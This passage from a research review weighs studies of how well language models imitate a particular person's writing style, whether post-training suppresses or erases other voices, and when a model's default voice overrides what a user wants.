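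Wang and colleagues conclude that models can partly imitate people in structured genres such as news and email but struggle with blogs and forums. The results without samples complicate that conclusion, because most of the gap between emails and blogs was already there. Adding samples raised the verification rate by 10 or 11 points for emails and by 7 to 11 for blogs. But the rate for emails could rise by only about 15 points, so samples achieved most of the possible improvement there.

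Attribution shows the benefit of samples more clearly. When models were given five samples, the network ranked the right sender in its top five of 150 about twice as often as when they were given none, and about three-quarters as often as it did for real emails. That is encouraging for the user with the three emails, but Wang and colleagues don't list removing signatures among the steps they took to clean the emails. If the senders' names were still there, a model could have revealed the sender just by copying the sign-off.

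Prompted imitations usually fail authorship verification. Zeng and Nini found this with GPT-4o in emails, text messages and tweets (*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, 2026). The emails came from the archive of the energy company Enron, in a version without signatures or routine greetings. They also had the model rewrite text by someone other than the person it was imitating, so shared content couldn't help the imitation pass.

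Wang and colleagues tried giving models 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 writing samples, and none of their four measures changed much. The models may have learned all they could from the first two samples, but a very strong prior, like Model B's in the earlier example about greetings, would produce a similar result.

The choice of samples mattered more. When Wang and colleagues picked samples on the same topic as the new text, top-five attribution fell from 69% to 36% for emails and from 44% to 22% for blogs. They suggest that samples on one topic show too little of a person's range. If so, a user who wants an email about a late draft may get a closer imitation by providing three emails on different topics than three about late drafts.

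Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0, at which a model always picks its most likely next word. This could keep a model closer to its default voice, and may have made the imitations worse than those users would get. In the benchmark by Milička and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode did very well at a temperature of 1 but came second to last at 0.

### The model behind the imitation

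*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) describes the experiment on 50 bloggers more fully. Qwen3 32B wrote five posts for each blogger with each of four prompts, or 1,000 posts in all. Sawant then compared each set of five with five of the blogger's other posts, so the two sets didn't share content.

With only the summary, the average LUAR similarity was 0.484. Five samples raised it to 0.508, and a written profile of the blogger's style raised it to 0.502. A prompt combining samples with style statistics and contrasting posts by other bloggers reached 0.494. All four scores are well below the human floor of 0.626, and they differ from each other by less than the margin of error. If the gain from the five samples is real, it covers 9% of the distance from 0.484 to the human ceiling of 0.756.

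The model adjusted its style somewhat. LUAR's AUC for telling the intended bloggers apart was 0.918 when Sawant compared generated posts with each other, but only 0.632 when comparing them with real posts. On average, the generated posts had a similarity of 0.497 to posts by the intended blogger and 0.459 to posts by someone else.

In one of Sawant's examples, a blogger looked back at posts from a year earlier by inviting readers on a "Journey Inside My Mind" and listing links. Using the style profile, Qwen3 opened with "Cheers!!!" and a chatty "I mean", then moved on to how much growth and change happen in a short time. The result was informal in tone but otherwise a standard reflective essay.

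Sawant repeated the test on ten bloggers with GLM-4 32B, a model from another Chinese developer. Scores varied more with the prompt for this model, from 0.417 to 0.576, but all were still below the floor. The two models' imitations had an average LUAR similarity of 0.753 to each other, about the same as two sets of posts by the same blogger.

Gupta and Ishihara tested six newer models in December 2025 and January 2026. They gave each model three Amazon reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and asked for a review in a different product category. They supplied no summary, so the model also had to decide what to say. In one prompt, they asked only for the same writing style. In the other, they also gave guidance on style and told the model not to copy sentences.

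The test used the 100 most consistent reviewers from the original pool of 2,144. Any two real reviews by one of them were close enough to meet the study's LUAR threshold for same authorship, so a perfect imitator would have succeeded every time.

| Model | Successful imitations | Exact sentence matches, simple prompt | Exact sentence matches, prompt against copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
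| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 | 47 |

Gemini's average distance from the samples was 0.300, compared with 0.371 between reviews by two different people. The other five models were all farther from the samples than that. But each of Gemini's reviews contained three or four sentences that exactly matched the samples. When each person's own reviews were compared in the same way, there were only 58 exact matches across all 100 people.

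They conclude that copying largely explains Gemini's lead. They didn't remeasure the distances without the copied sentences, so it is unclear how well Gemini would have done on style alone. Copying is also a different kind of failure for a user than for a researcher, because someone who starts every bad-news email with the same three words may want the model to reuse them.

Consistent writers were easier to imitate, even within this selected group. The variation in a person's reviews correlated with the distance of the imitations at 0.66 for Gemini and 0.37 to 0.51 for Claude, Grok and the GPT models. Only DeepSeek showed no significant relationship. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference. The 0–2.5% success rates of the other five models were therefore measured on people who should have been relatively easy to imitate.

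The models were still easy to identify when they imitated these people. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier on word counts to decide whether one of the six models or a person had written a review. It was right 87% of the time on reviewers who weren't in its training data. It did worst on Gemini, whose reviews it often misclassified as human.

Some of the clues may have been superficial. The 20 most useful words and phrases include "don't", "I've" and "you're" twice each, probably because the program treated straight and curly apostrophes as different characters. Even so, the result suggests that a model keeps some of its own habits when given samples to imitate.

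### Why the measures disagree

In *PersonalBench*, the results depend heavily on the measure. GLM-4 also judged Qwen3's posts. It used ten posts by each blogger to write five yes-or-no questions, each about one trait of the blogger's style. It then checked every generated post for those traits and decided separately whether the blogger could have written it.

| Source of the posts | LUAR similarity | Traits present | Judged to be by the blogger |
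|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 0.484 | 38% | 22% |
| Five samples | 0.508 | 43% | 31% |
| Style profile | 0.502 | 54% | 29% |
| Samples, statistics and contrasting posts | 0.494 | 45% | 36% |
| The real blogger | 0.756 | 43% | 30% |
| A different blogger | 0.626 | 39% | 7% |

The posts written from a profile had more of the blogger's traits than the blogger's own posts did. Sawant attributes this to the test being circular. Qwen3 wrote the profile by reading the blogger's posts and describing features such as tone, vocabulary and quirks. The judge made its list of traits in much the same way, so both contain the traits a language model tends to pick out in someone's writing. The prompt also told Qwen3 to follow every detail of the profile, so a blogger who sometimes uses three exclamation marks might get them in every imitation, although many of their real posts have none.

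The traits did not distinguish the blogger well from others. Posts by a different blogger showed 39% of them, compared with 43% for the real blogger's posts. When Sawant had the judge list traits again for the same blogger, two lists of five shared only about two traits.

The judge's direct verdicts were more favorable to the model. It accepted 31% of the posts written with samples, about the same as for the real blogger's posts. But it also accepted 22% of those written without information about style, compared with 7% for a different blogger's posts. The judge compared each generated post with the real post behind the summary, so shared content probably helped too.

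Across the 1,000 posts, LUAR similarity correlated at 0.013 with the share of traits present and at 0.026 with function-word similarity, and the latter two correlated with each other at 0.067. A post's score on one measure is therefore almost no help in predicting its score on another. Sawant concludes that the three measure different things.

Random error also lowers correlations. Suppose two measures have a true correlation of 0.5, but only 30% of the variation in each is real and the rest is noise. The observed correlation would be 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15. The unstable lists of traits must have added noise, but it would have to be extreme to lower the correlation to 0.013 on its own.

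Wang and colleagues' own results contain a similar disagreement. The next table gives averages for three models with five samples, on a subset of the writers. The "nearest style" column shows how often a text was closer to the right author's usual habits than to anyone else's.

| Genre | Verified | Top-five attribution | Nearest style | Passed as human by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 96% | 90% | 60% | 9% |
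| Emails | 95% | 69% | 72% | 37% |
| Forums | 68% | 35% | 72% | 11% |
| Blogs | 19% | 44% | 83% | 9% |

Blogs were by far the hardest genre to imitate when judged by verification, but the easiest when judged by the nearest style. On that second measure, the models did about as well as real posts in the full collection, at 82%.

These results are compatible because a generated post can be far from every blogger's style and still be slightly nearer to the right one. Wang and colleagues found that imitations generated with samples were closer to the author's habits than texts generated without them, but the author's real texts were closer still. Bloggers also tend to have visible quirks, such as strings of exclamation marks, which a model can copy without changing much else.

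None of these studies asked readers whether the imitations sounded right. Readers might also like a text for reasons unrelated to the target voice. University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) describes research in which educated lay readers often preferred the quality of AI writing, even when the model was only prompted.

### Studies in which imitation succeeds

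Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, report far better results. They tested five models from the Llama, Qwen and Mixtral families on academic essays, using 1,000 authors for each combination of model and prompt type. They then used a program to classify whether the model's text and the author's own text were by the same person.

| What the model received | Texts accepted as the author's |
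|---|---|
| Statistics about the author's style | 3–7% |
| One paragraph, with an instruction to change the topic | 68–95% |
| Two paragraphs | 91–100% |
| The first half of an essay, to continue | 97–100% |

The program is probably the main reason for the difference. Jemama and Kumar built each of its same-author pairs from the first and last 500 words of a single essay, so the two passages shared a topic as well as an author. The program compared character sequences and embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a general-purpose network that Gupta and Ishihara used to measure similarity of topic.

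The classifier labeled 97.5% of the essay pairs correctly, but that doesn't show that it was recognizing style. On a second collection of more conversational essays, it missed 27% of the same-author pairs. When a model continues an essay, it naturally stays on the same topic, so we would expect a nearly perfect score for continuations whatever their style.

The results without samples support this explanation. Jemama and Kumar gave models only statistics about style and let them choose any topic, and the models nearly always failed. In Wang and colleagues' email test, models without samples received a summary of the content, and about 85% of their emails passed.

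Topic explains less of the result for the single-paragraph prompt, which told the models to write about something else, so some of the 68–95% may be real imitation. But Jemama and Kumar don't report whether the models followed that instruction or whether they copied phrases from the paragraph.

Even the successful imitations were more predictable than human writing. Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, averaged 29.5 for the human essays and about 15 or 16 for the generated ones. Writing samples reduced this difference. For the two Llama models, average perplexity rose from about 9 or 10 with statistics alone to between 15 and 20 with one or two sample paragraphs.

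The four studies with full results therefore asked different questions:

| Study | Content of the new text | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Same as the hidden text | The hidden text, for verification | 17–21% verified for blogs, 95–97% for news |
| Sawant | Same as the hidden text | Other posts by the blogger | Below the human floor |
| Gupta and Ishihara | A new product category | The samples | 0–32.5% success |
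| Jemama and Kumar | A new topic, or the rest of the essay | The author's essay | 68–100% accepted with samples |

The better results mostly come from tests where shared content could help the model pass. In Wang and colleagues' blog tests, though, the verification network rejected most posts despite their shared content.

### Whether LUAR exaggerates the gap

*PersonalBench* found that Qwen3's imitations of a blogger were less similar to the blogger's writing than a stranger's posts were. Part of that gap may exist only because LUAR, the similarity measure, is sensitive to machine text.

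Researchers already use embeddings of this kind to detect machine-generated text. *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations* (2024) describes one such method, and *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026) notes that style features learned from human authors can also separate human from machine text.

Zeng and Nini found that two embedding methods, LUAR and STAR, rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected texts by real strangers. The imitations also had a more varied vocabulary than the target authors' writing, with fewer of the repetitions typical of one person's writing. They suggest that the embeddings may be partly detecting AI text. Two other methods, which hide most content words and look mainly at grammar and function words, rejected imitations slightly less reliably than strangers' texts. On those measures, the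 imitations don't seem farther from the target author's writing than a stranger's texts are.

Besides LUAR's ability to distinguish the bloggers that the model was imitating, Sawant cites two results against the objection that LUAR only separates people from machines. First, similarity falls in steps, from 0.918 between posts by Qwen3 to 0.753 between posts by Qwen3 and GLM-4, and to between 0.45 and 0.49 between generated and real posts. A detector that did only that would not produce the middle step. Second, GLM-4's scores varied widely with the prompt. Both results show that LUAR detects more than machine origin, but neither rules out a component common to all machine text.

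Sawant acknowledges that the difference in format may widen the gap further. The real posts were whatever people chose to write between 1999 and 2004, while the model had to turn a neutral summary into two or three paragraphs.

Subtracting one similarity score from another roughly removes the effect of whatever all the generated posts share. Real posts were 0.130 more similar to others by the same blogger than to a stranger's. Generated posts were 0.038 more similar to the intended blogger's posts than to someone else's, which is 29% of the human difference. Similarities aren't strictly additive, and shared topics probably contributed to the 0.038. Still, 29% is a fairer estimate of how much individual style the model reproduced than its below-floor score.

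If every reply has a feature that human writing lacks, that feature is part of the model's voice, and LUAR's scores correctly reflect it. But reflecting it also makes the scores a poor guide to whether a colleague would find the model's email less like the user than a stranger's email.

### The missing base-model comparison

These imitation studies show that instruct models keep a recognizable voice while imitating other people, but not that post-training caused it, because none of them compared an instruct model with its base model. A base model given the same samples might do no better, since inferring someone's habits from a few texts is hard.

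The task itself may also contribute. In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 wrote the summaries, so every prompt contained neutral assistant prose along with the author's samples. A model could copy some of that wording regardless of its training.

A better experiment would present the samples as a document that a base model can continue, with a short summary above each post and a new summary at the end. Researchers could test the base and instruct versions of one model with and without the samples, and compare how far the samples moved each version toward the human ceiling. They would also need a rule for base-model output that goes off topic.

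Sawant expects that closing the gap will require further training, such as fine-tuning on the author's writing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared this kind of fine-tuning with prompting. Even if fine-tuning improved imitation, it would not show which earlier stage of training had made imitation difficult.

Continuation experiments are the closest existing substitute for the missing comparison. Milička and colleagues found that a base model came closest to human style when continuing English texts. But continuing a text is easier than writing a new one in the same voice, because the opening already sets the subject, situation and tone. Jemama and Kumar also had models continue essays, a task that a base model could have done in the same format. But their instruct models already scored between 97% and 100%, so a base model could hardly have scored higher.

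## Whether other voices are erased or only suppressed

When an instruct model keeps its default voice despite being asked for another, post-training may have suppressed the other voice, making it improbable while leaving the model able to write in it. Or post-training may have erased that voice by overwriting the weights that made it possible. A suppressed voice should return with a better prompt, a little fine-tuning or weaker post-training, but the model would have to learn an erased voice again.

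Whether post-training erases a voice or only suppresses it is a different question for famous and unknown writers. A base model trained on Virginia Woolf's novels may have stored something of her voice. When a user supplies three emails as samples, no model has ever stored that user's voice, so post-training could only have erased a more general ability to pick up habits from samples and write in them.

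If a little fine-tuning brings a voice back, that suggests post-training only suppressed it, but doesn't prove it, because fine-tuning can also teach a voice. An instruct model that writes convincing Woolf after training on 50 pages of her work may have kept the voice, or may have learned it from those pages. Comparing it with a model never trained on Woolf would help. If the instruct model needed 50 pages and the other model needed 500, the instruct model had probably kept most of the voice. If both needed 500, post-training had probably erased it.

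Another sign that a voice was only suppressed would be the return of something the fine-tuning data didn't teach. The experiment by Dierking and colleagues comes close, because models trained only to recognize values began following instructions again. The models had evidently kept the ability to choose answers on either side. For writing style, the AuthBench results suggest that the difficulty isn't in recognition.

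### What post-training changes, word by word

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), an influential early paper, argued that post-training changes little beyond a model's style. The researchers had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 requests. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember".

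Lin and colleagues also got assistant-like answers from base models without further training, by giving them a system prompt and three examples written in an assistant's style. With that prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat their post-trained versions in the researchers' evaluation.

So the assistant's voice was already one of many available in the base model, but this doesn't show that the others survived post-training. The percentages also make the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model was always continuing text that the chat model had begun. After "I hope this message finds", almost any model will write "you well". A more relevant test would do the reverse and measure how highly the chat model ranks each successive word of a terse human email.

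Later work has found changes well beyond stylistic words, including a narrower range of meaning in Olmo 3's answers. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that variety of meaning kept falling as the number of SFT examples rose. Larger post-trained models were also less varied than smaller ones, probably because they fit the post-training data more closely. Base models did not show this pattern. A modified training method reversed the effect of adding examples, so more training does not have to reduce variety. But a fall in variety is not enough to tell whether the missing answers are erased or just improbable.

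### What a prompt can bring back

Prompting is a cleaner test than fine-tuning because it doesn't change the model's weights. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, to write a short hint for each request, then gave the hint and the request to another model. They tried the hints on four commercial models, collecting 64 replies to each of 100 open-ended prompts, grouping the replies by meaning and counting the groups.

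The hints multiplied the number of groups by 4.5 to 10. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number rose from 2.8 to 28.5, and the average quality score from an AI judge rose from 90.2 to 94.3. Combining the hints with verbalized sampling increased variety further. The models could evidently produce far more variety than they usually did. However, they received a separate hint for each reply, and some hints proposed specific ideas, so part of the variety came from the hints. The number of groups also measures differences in content, not voice.

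Karouzos and colleagues cite Verine and colleagues (2025), who found that changing the sampling temperature can't recover variety lost in training. They also cite Yun and colleagues (2025), who found that chat templates, the markup around a message, themselves reduce variety. If the markup narrows the output, the model must still be capable of more variety without it, which again points to suppression.

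Adding more excerpts of an author's writing to a prompt doesn't necessarily improve imitation. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested prompts with up to 20 excerpts per author, and imitation was best with five. The researchers speculate that further excerpts add little information about style and may be more than the model can handle.

### Turning post-training down

Developers can also weaken post-training after the fact by adding only part of its weight changes to the base model, as Jang and colleagues did:

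W(s) = W_base + s × (W_instruct − W_base)

A mixture with a strength s of 0 is the base model, and one with a strength of 1 is the instruct model. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine strengths for each of 18 models on 21 language tasks, with worked examples in the prompt. The best strength was below 1 for all 18 models, and often between 0.5 and 0.6. The base version beat the instruct version for half of the models, and a mixture beat both for 17.

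With nine strengths to choose from, the best one would usually be below 1 by chance alone, so the size of the gains is more informative. On a scale of 0 to 100, the best mixture scored between 0.4 and 5.3 points higher than the instruct model. For Llama 3 8B, the base model scored 59.4, the instruct model scored 58.3, and an equal mixture of the two scored 61.9.

This method restores part of the base model, so it can't show what the instruct model had kept. Even an ability that post-training had completely erased would return as s approached 0. The results do show that a model can regain some skill at using examples without giving up all of its post-training. But the tasks were of kinds such as classifying text and extracting answers, and İrsoy and colleagues note that an instruct model's chattiness can make such answers hard to score. They didn't measure whether the mixtures were better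 at matching a writer's style.

### Training on one author's writing

Liu, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) made an early comparison of prompting and fine-tuning for style in *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*. They used Llama 2 7B and books by ten authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older works. They fine-tuned the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. A classifier predicted which of the ten authors each output imitated. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

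| Version of Llama 2 7B | What it received | Correct author |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Five excerpts in the prompt | 69.3% |
| Base | Ten excerpts in the prompt | 68.0% |
| Chat | The author's name and an instruction | 26.3% |
| Base, fine-tuned | Training on the author's books | 87.9% |

The chat model's low score can't settle whether post-training erased other voices, because the model was given no excerpts. The fine-tuned model's success can't settle it either, because that model was trained from the base version, which had no post-training. Some of its success also came from content. On prompts designed to produce character names, hiding people's names during training lowered the classifier's accuracy for Jane Austen from 100% to 76%.

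In *StyleAdaptedLM*, Ramu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter on a base model, using writing from Reddit users, Enron employees, news organizations and a company's marketing emails. When they added the same adapter to the instruct version, it still produced the learned style, although it had been trained without the instruct version's weights. Post-training had therefore left the model responsive to the same changes. This is easier to explain if post-training hadn't overwritten much of what the base model used to produce style.

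The style scores complicate this, because prompting alone did as well as the adapter or better. For one Enron employee, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.97 out of 1 with samples in the prompt and 0.94 with the adapter. If those scores are right, there was hardly anything for the adapter to recover. But they come from a yes-or-no classifier for each author, built on LUAR embeddings. A text could pass because it resembles that author more than the others in the training data, yet still fall well below the human floor that Sawant used.

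### What readers made of fine-tuned imitations

Human readers' judgments give a better idea of how much fine-tuning adds. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Tuhin Chakrabarty and Paramveer Dhillon recruited 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programs, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers: 20 excerpts, an expert description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what the passage should say.

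For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works, except for the passage the model would have to imitate. The writers and 131 other readers then compared human and AI imitations without knowing which was which. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which a majority preferred the AI version.

| Judges and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
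|---|---|---|
| Writers: closer to the author's style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Writers: better written | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Other readers: closer to the author's style | 47.3% | 80.0% |
| Other readers: better written | 56.0% | 68.9% |

The rival texts were imitations too, so the result doesn't show that readers preferred the AI version to the author's own writing. The two columns also cover different sets of authors, and the first combines three models while the second includes only GPT-4o. Those differences are unlikely to explain the rise from 28% to 81%.

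Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, report the same experiment with 516 general readers and add a test with AI detectors. One detector, Pangram, flagged 97% of the prompted imitations but 3% of the fine-tuned ones. So the default voice was still recognizable when the prompt included 20 excerpts and an expert's description, but fine-tuning on one author's books almost removed what the detector was picking up.

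They also found almost no relationship between the size of an author's collected works and readers' preference for the imitation. We would expect this if fine-tuning mostly brought out voices that GPT-4o had already learned, and it probably had learned these, since the authors are famous. But even the smallest collections were large. At the quoted price of $25 per million training tokens, fine-tuning on the cheapest author used nearly 900,000 tokens, and the median was about three million. Perhaps all 30 collections were big enough to teach the voice from scratch.

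Skobelev and colleagues show why successful fine-tuning is such weak evidence of suppression. They compared how often two answers from a model match with how often two people's answers match. They call these the collision probabilities of the model, C(q), and of people, C(p), and prove that:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as the model's distribution of answers, q, approaches the human one, p. Any model that learns the human distribution well enough must therefore reach the human level of variety, whether or not it had that variety before. In one of their experiments, models that started from random weights, and so had nothing to recover, still got closer to the target level with more data.

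In the survey experiments, it took about 3,000 examples to bring every model within 10% of the human level of variety. Fine-tuning on human solutions to programming problems made the overly uniform models more varied and the overly varied ones less so. The models could evidently still learn human variety after post-training, but they may have relearned it rather than recovered variety that post-training had only suppressed.

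### More variety without more control

Developers could also train a model directly to be more varied, but that might not help a user who wants a particular voice, because a model can score higher on variety by adopting a new default style. Albalak and colleagues found large changes in default style when they trained Qwen3 8B with two reinforcement learning methods, Diversified GRPO and DARLING. Both methods rewarded replies that were good, different from one another and different from the original model's. The last column shows the hints for comparison.

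| Average across replies | Original model | Diversified GRPO | DARLING | Hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 261 | 23 | 410 | 141 |
| Words per sentence | 12.9 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 20.9 |
| Share with a list | 43% | 0.5% | 86% | 8% |
| Shift in function words | – | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.045 |

The last row measures how much the proportions of common function words differ from the original model's, with 0 meaning no change. When asked to name a UFC fighter, the model trained with Diversified GRPO gave only a name and a nickname, while the DARLING version added a bulleted analysis of the fighter's career.

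Diversified GRPO raised the average distance between replies from 12.3 to 34.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, more than any other method. The user with the terse emails might like the result, but someone who writes long, rambling emails would be worse off than before. The experiment didn't include requests for a particular style, so it can't show whether greater variety made the models easier to steer. Even the hints, which changed function words the least, nearly halved the length of replies and made sentences much longer.

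### What recovery costs

Restoring a voice usually makes a model worse at following instructions. Ramu and colleagues measured this decline with IFEval, which tests whether replies meet explicit constraints. The table shows the percentage of correct replies, averaged across the target styles.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model, no target style | 77.1 | 57.7 | 70.6 |
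| About 3,500 tokens of samples in the prompt | 62.4 | 40.3 | 54.4 |
| About 7,000 tokens of samples in the prompt | 60.3 | 39.1 | 52.2 |
| Fine-tuning the instruct model | 58.8 | 45.0 | 53.4 |
| Adding an adapter trained on the base model | 72.0 | 48.3 | 64.1 |

Even putting samples in the prompt lowered the score by 15 to 17 points, so if a user pastes in pages of old emails, the model may leave out a detail such as the day. The adapter did the least damage for all three models, lowering scores by 5 to 9 points, far less than Spectrum Tuning lowered Gemma's.

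Weakening post-training has a similar drawback. At the strengths that were best for using examples, the models in İrsoy and colleagues' study lost between 0.9 and 16.6 points on AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares answers to open-ended requests. The tradeoff was often better in larger models. At a strength of 0.625, Llama 3 70B improved by 4.9% on the tasks with examples, while its AlpacaEval score fell by no more than 1%.

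Coherence can also suffer. Diversified GRPO lowered Qwen3's quality score, which includes coherence, from 90.5 to 77.3. The fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o beat trained writers, but only in passages of up to 450 words. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words at $81 per author, which they note excludes the human work of turning the raw output into a coherent book.

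For most users, the main obstacle is the amount of writing that fine-tuning requires. Ramu and colleagues used about 54,000 tokens from each Reddit user and between 108,000 and 352,000 from each Enron employee. Liu and colleagues measured what happens with less:

| Training text per author | Correct author |
|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 11% |
| 28,000 tokens | 44% |
| 56,000 tokens | 81% |
| 80,000 tokens | 88% |

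After fine-tuning on 4,000 tokens, the imitations were attributed correctly no more often than chance. Putting five excerpts, about 1,300 tokens in total, in the base model's prompt worked better than fine-tuning on 28,000 tokens. In Skobelev and colleagues' survey experiments, fine-tuning on small training sets even made one model's answers more uniform than before. The user's terse email about the late draft is about 30 tokens long, so it would take more than 900 emails of that length to reach 28,000 tokens.

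## When a default overrides what the user wants

A model that keeps its default voice isn't always failing its user, who may only want the email finished. A default overrides what a user wants only if four conditions hold:

1. The user wanted a voice other than the default.
2. The prompt conveyed that voice, through a description, samples or context.
3. The model kept to its default, at least in part.
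4. The user would object on noticing the difference.

A default overrides what the user wants only when four conditions hold: the user has a preference, the model could have detected it, the default caused the model to miss it, and the user would care about the difference. If the model writes more tersely than the user does, for example, its default isn't the cause. If the user wouldn't care about the difference, the failure matters only to someone measuring it. The user with the three terse emails meets all four conditions if they would delete "I hope this message finds you well" once a colleague pointed it out.

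### Hard cases

A default can override a voice only if the prompt conveys one, either by request or through context. If a user asks for an email about a late draft and the prompt gives no sign of the style they want, the default may be badly chosen, but it hasn't overridden anything. If the user asks for a reply in a thread that already contains six of their own messages, a human assistant would infer that the reply should sound like them. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise lets context alone change the style.

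A user who asks a model to "make it professional" is often asking for the default voice, since assistant prose is already formal and orderly. But the terse email about Section 2 could be made professional by adding capitals and cutting the joke. If that was all the user wanted, a model that also adds a greeting, a longer apology and a line of thanks overrides the rest of their voice. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), a study of AI writing tools, found that suggestions often fell back on generic professional rhetoric unless the system had a profile of the writer's style. With a profile, writers' sense of owning the text rose by about 0.43 points on the study's scale, and they used about 5 percentage points more of the AI's text. This suggests that some people who accept generic professional prose would prefer professional prose in their own style.

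Another user asks the model to "write like me", gets something more polished than their own writing and prefers it. The default hasn't overridden this user's wishes, because they don't object. They may have meant the way they write at their best. But someone who has seen only the polished version can't compare it with a closer imitation of their writing, so a fair test would show them both.

Few people can describe their own style, so a definition of overriding that required a description would exclude nearly every case. Writing samples should also count as conveying a voice if a careful human reader could infer it from them. If the user provides neither a description nor samples, the default overrides nothing, though the model could ask for a sample, such as an old email.

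The hardest case is a user who asks for their own voice ten times, gets the default each time and gives up. Their eleventh prompt gives no sign of the voice they want, so it doesn't meet the conditions for overriding, even though neither the model nor the user's wishes have changed. A company that counted complaints about style would see them stop. The conditions therefore have to cover the user's whole history with the model, or they will miss the worst cases of overriding. Even then, it is hard to tell a user who has given up from one who has come to like the default.

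### Asking a model to preserve a voice

When a user asks a model to edit a draft, the draft is a sample of their voice. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stories came from sources such as Reddit and recorded oral histories. One prompt asked only for a rewrite, another for an improved story with the same meaning, and a third for an improved story that preserved the author's voice and emotional tone.

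Van Nuenen compared 13 features of style in texts before and after three language models revised them. When the prompt simply asked for improvement, each feature shifted in the same direction in all three models. Function words, contractions and first-person pronouns became rarer, while words grew longer and vocabulary more varied. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made the shift 32% smaller on average but didn't change its direction.

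That instruction prevented additions, such as dramatic phrasing, better than it prevented losses, such as dropped contractions. This matters for the fourth condition because an author is probably more likely to notice a new flourish than a missing "I'd".

The experiment gives good evidence that a model can drift toward a more polished register even when given a sample of a voice and told to keep it. But the prompt also asked for improvement, which invites some change. Van Nuenen had no human editors for comparison, and they might also have spelled out contractions and cut repetition. No one asked the stories' writers whether they minded the changes.

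### Editing a draft back into one's own voice

For *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues asked the writers themselves. They recruited 100 people online and analyzed the results for 81, leaving out those who didn't finish or never edited a draft. Each participant chose six of eight kinds of personal writing, favoring those in which their own style mattered to them. The options were thank-you letters, apologies, condolences, wedding or birthday speeches, wedding vows, eulogies, letters to old friends and messages of encouragement.

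For each task, participants first listed invented details. They wrote two of the six texts alone. For the other four, OpenAI's o4-mini turned their details into a draft of about 150 words, and they spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like them.

The researchers measured style with LUAR, the authorship embedding. Given one unassisted text and 81 candidates, LUAR ranked the same person's other text first 45% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. The table shows estimated similarities for the tasks in which participants gave personal style the highest importance. These made up 79% of the tasks with a model's draft.

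| Similarity of the draft to | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's unassisted writing | 0.507 | 0.562 |
| Text written by the model | 0.730 | 0.691 |

Editing helped on both measures. It also moved the drafts toward the participant's own style more than toward other people's, so the edits did more than make the text sound generically human. But the edited drafts were still much closer to the model's writing than to the participants' unassisted writing. They were also closer to other participants' edited drafts than to the same person's unassisted writing. The pattern was the same with Wegmann's style embedding.

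Participants, however, rated their edited drafts as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations). Their ratings of the drafts correlated at only 0.24 with LUAR's scores. When asked how they would prefer to write such texts in future, 58 chose editing an AI draft, 20 chose writing alone and 3 chose using the draft unedited.

Baumler and colleagues found no sign that o4-mini's drafts picked up the participants' styles from the notes, but nobody had asked the model to match those styles, so this isn't a case of a model overriding a request. The study is more useful as a test of the fourth condition, because it shows how people react to what remains of a default voice.

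LUAR may detect things that don't matter to people. One participant tended to leave out the space after a comma. They added two lines to a birthday-style message, again leaving out the space and making the typo "anotjer", and the text's similarity to their own writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80. Correcting these slips lowered the score to 0.70, so they accounted for more than two-fifths of the gain. Few people would count missing spaces as part of their voice. LUAR also had only two unassisted texts per person to compare with, and those were written for different tasks, which may call for different registers.

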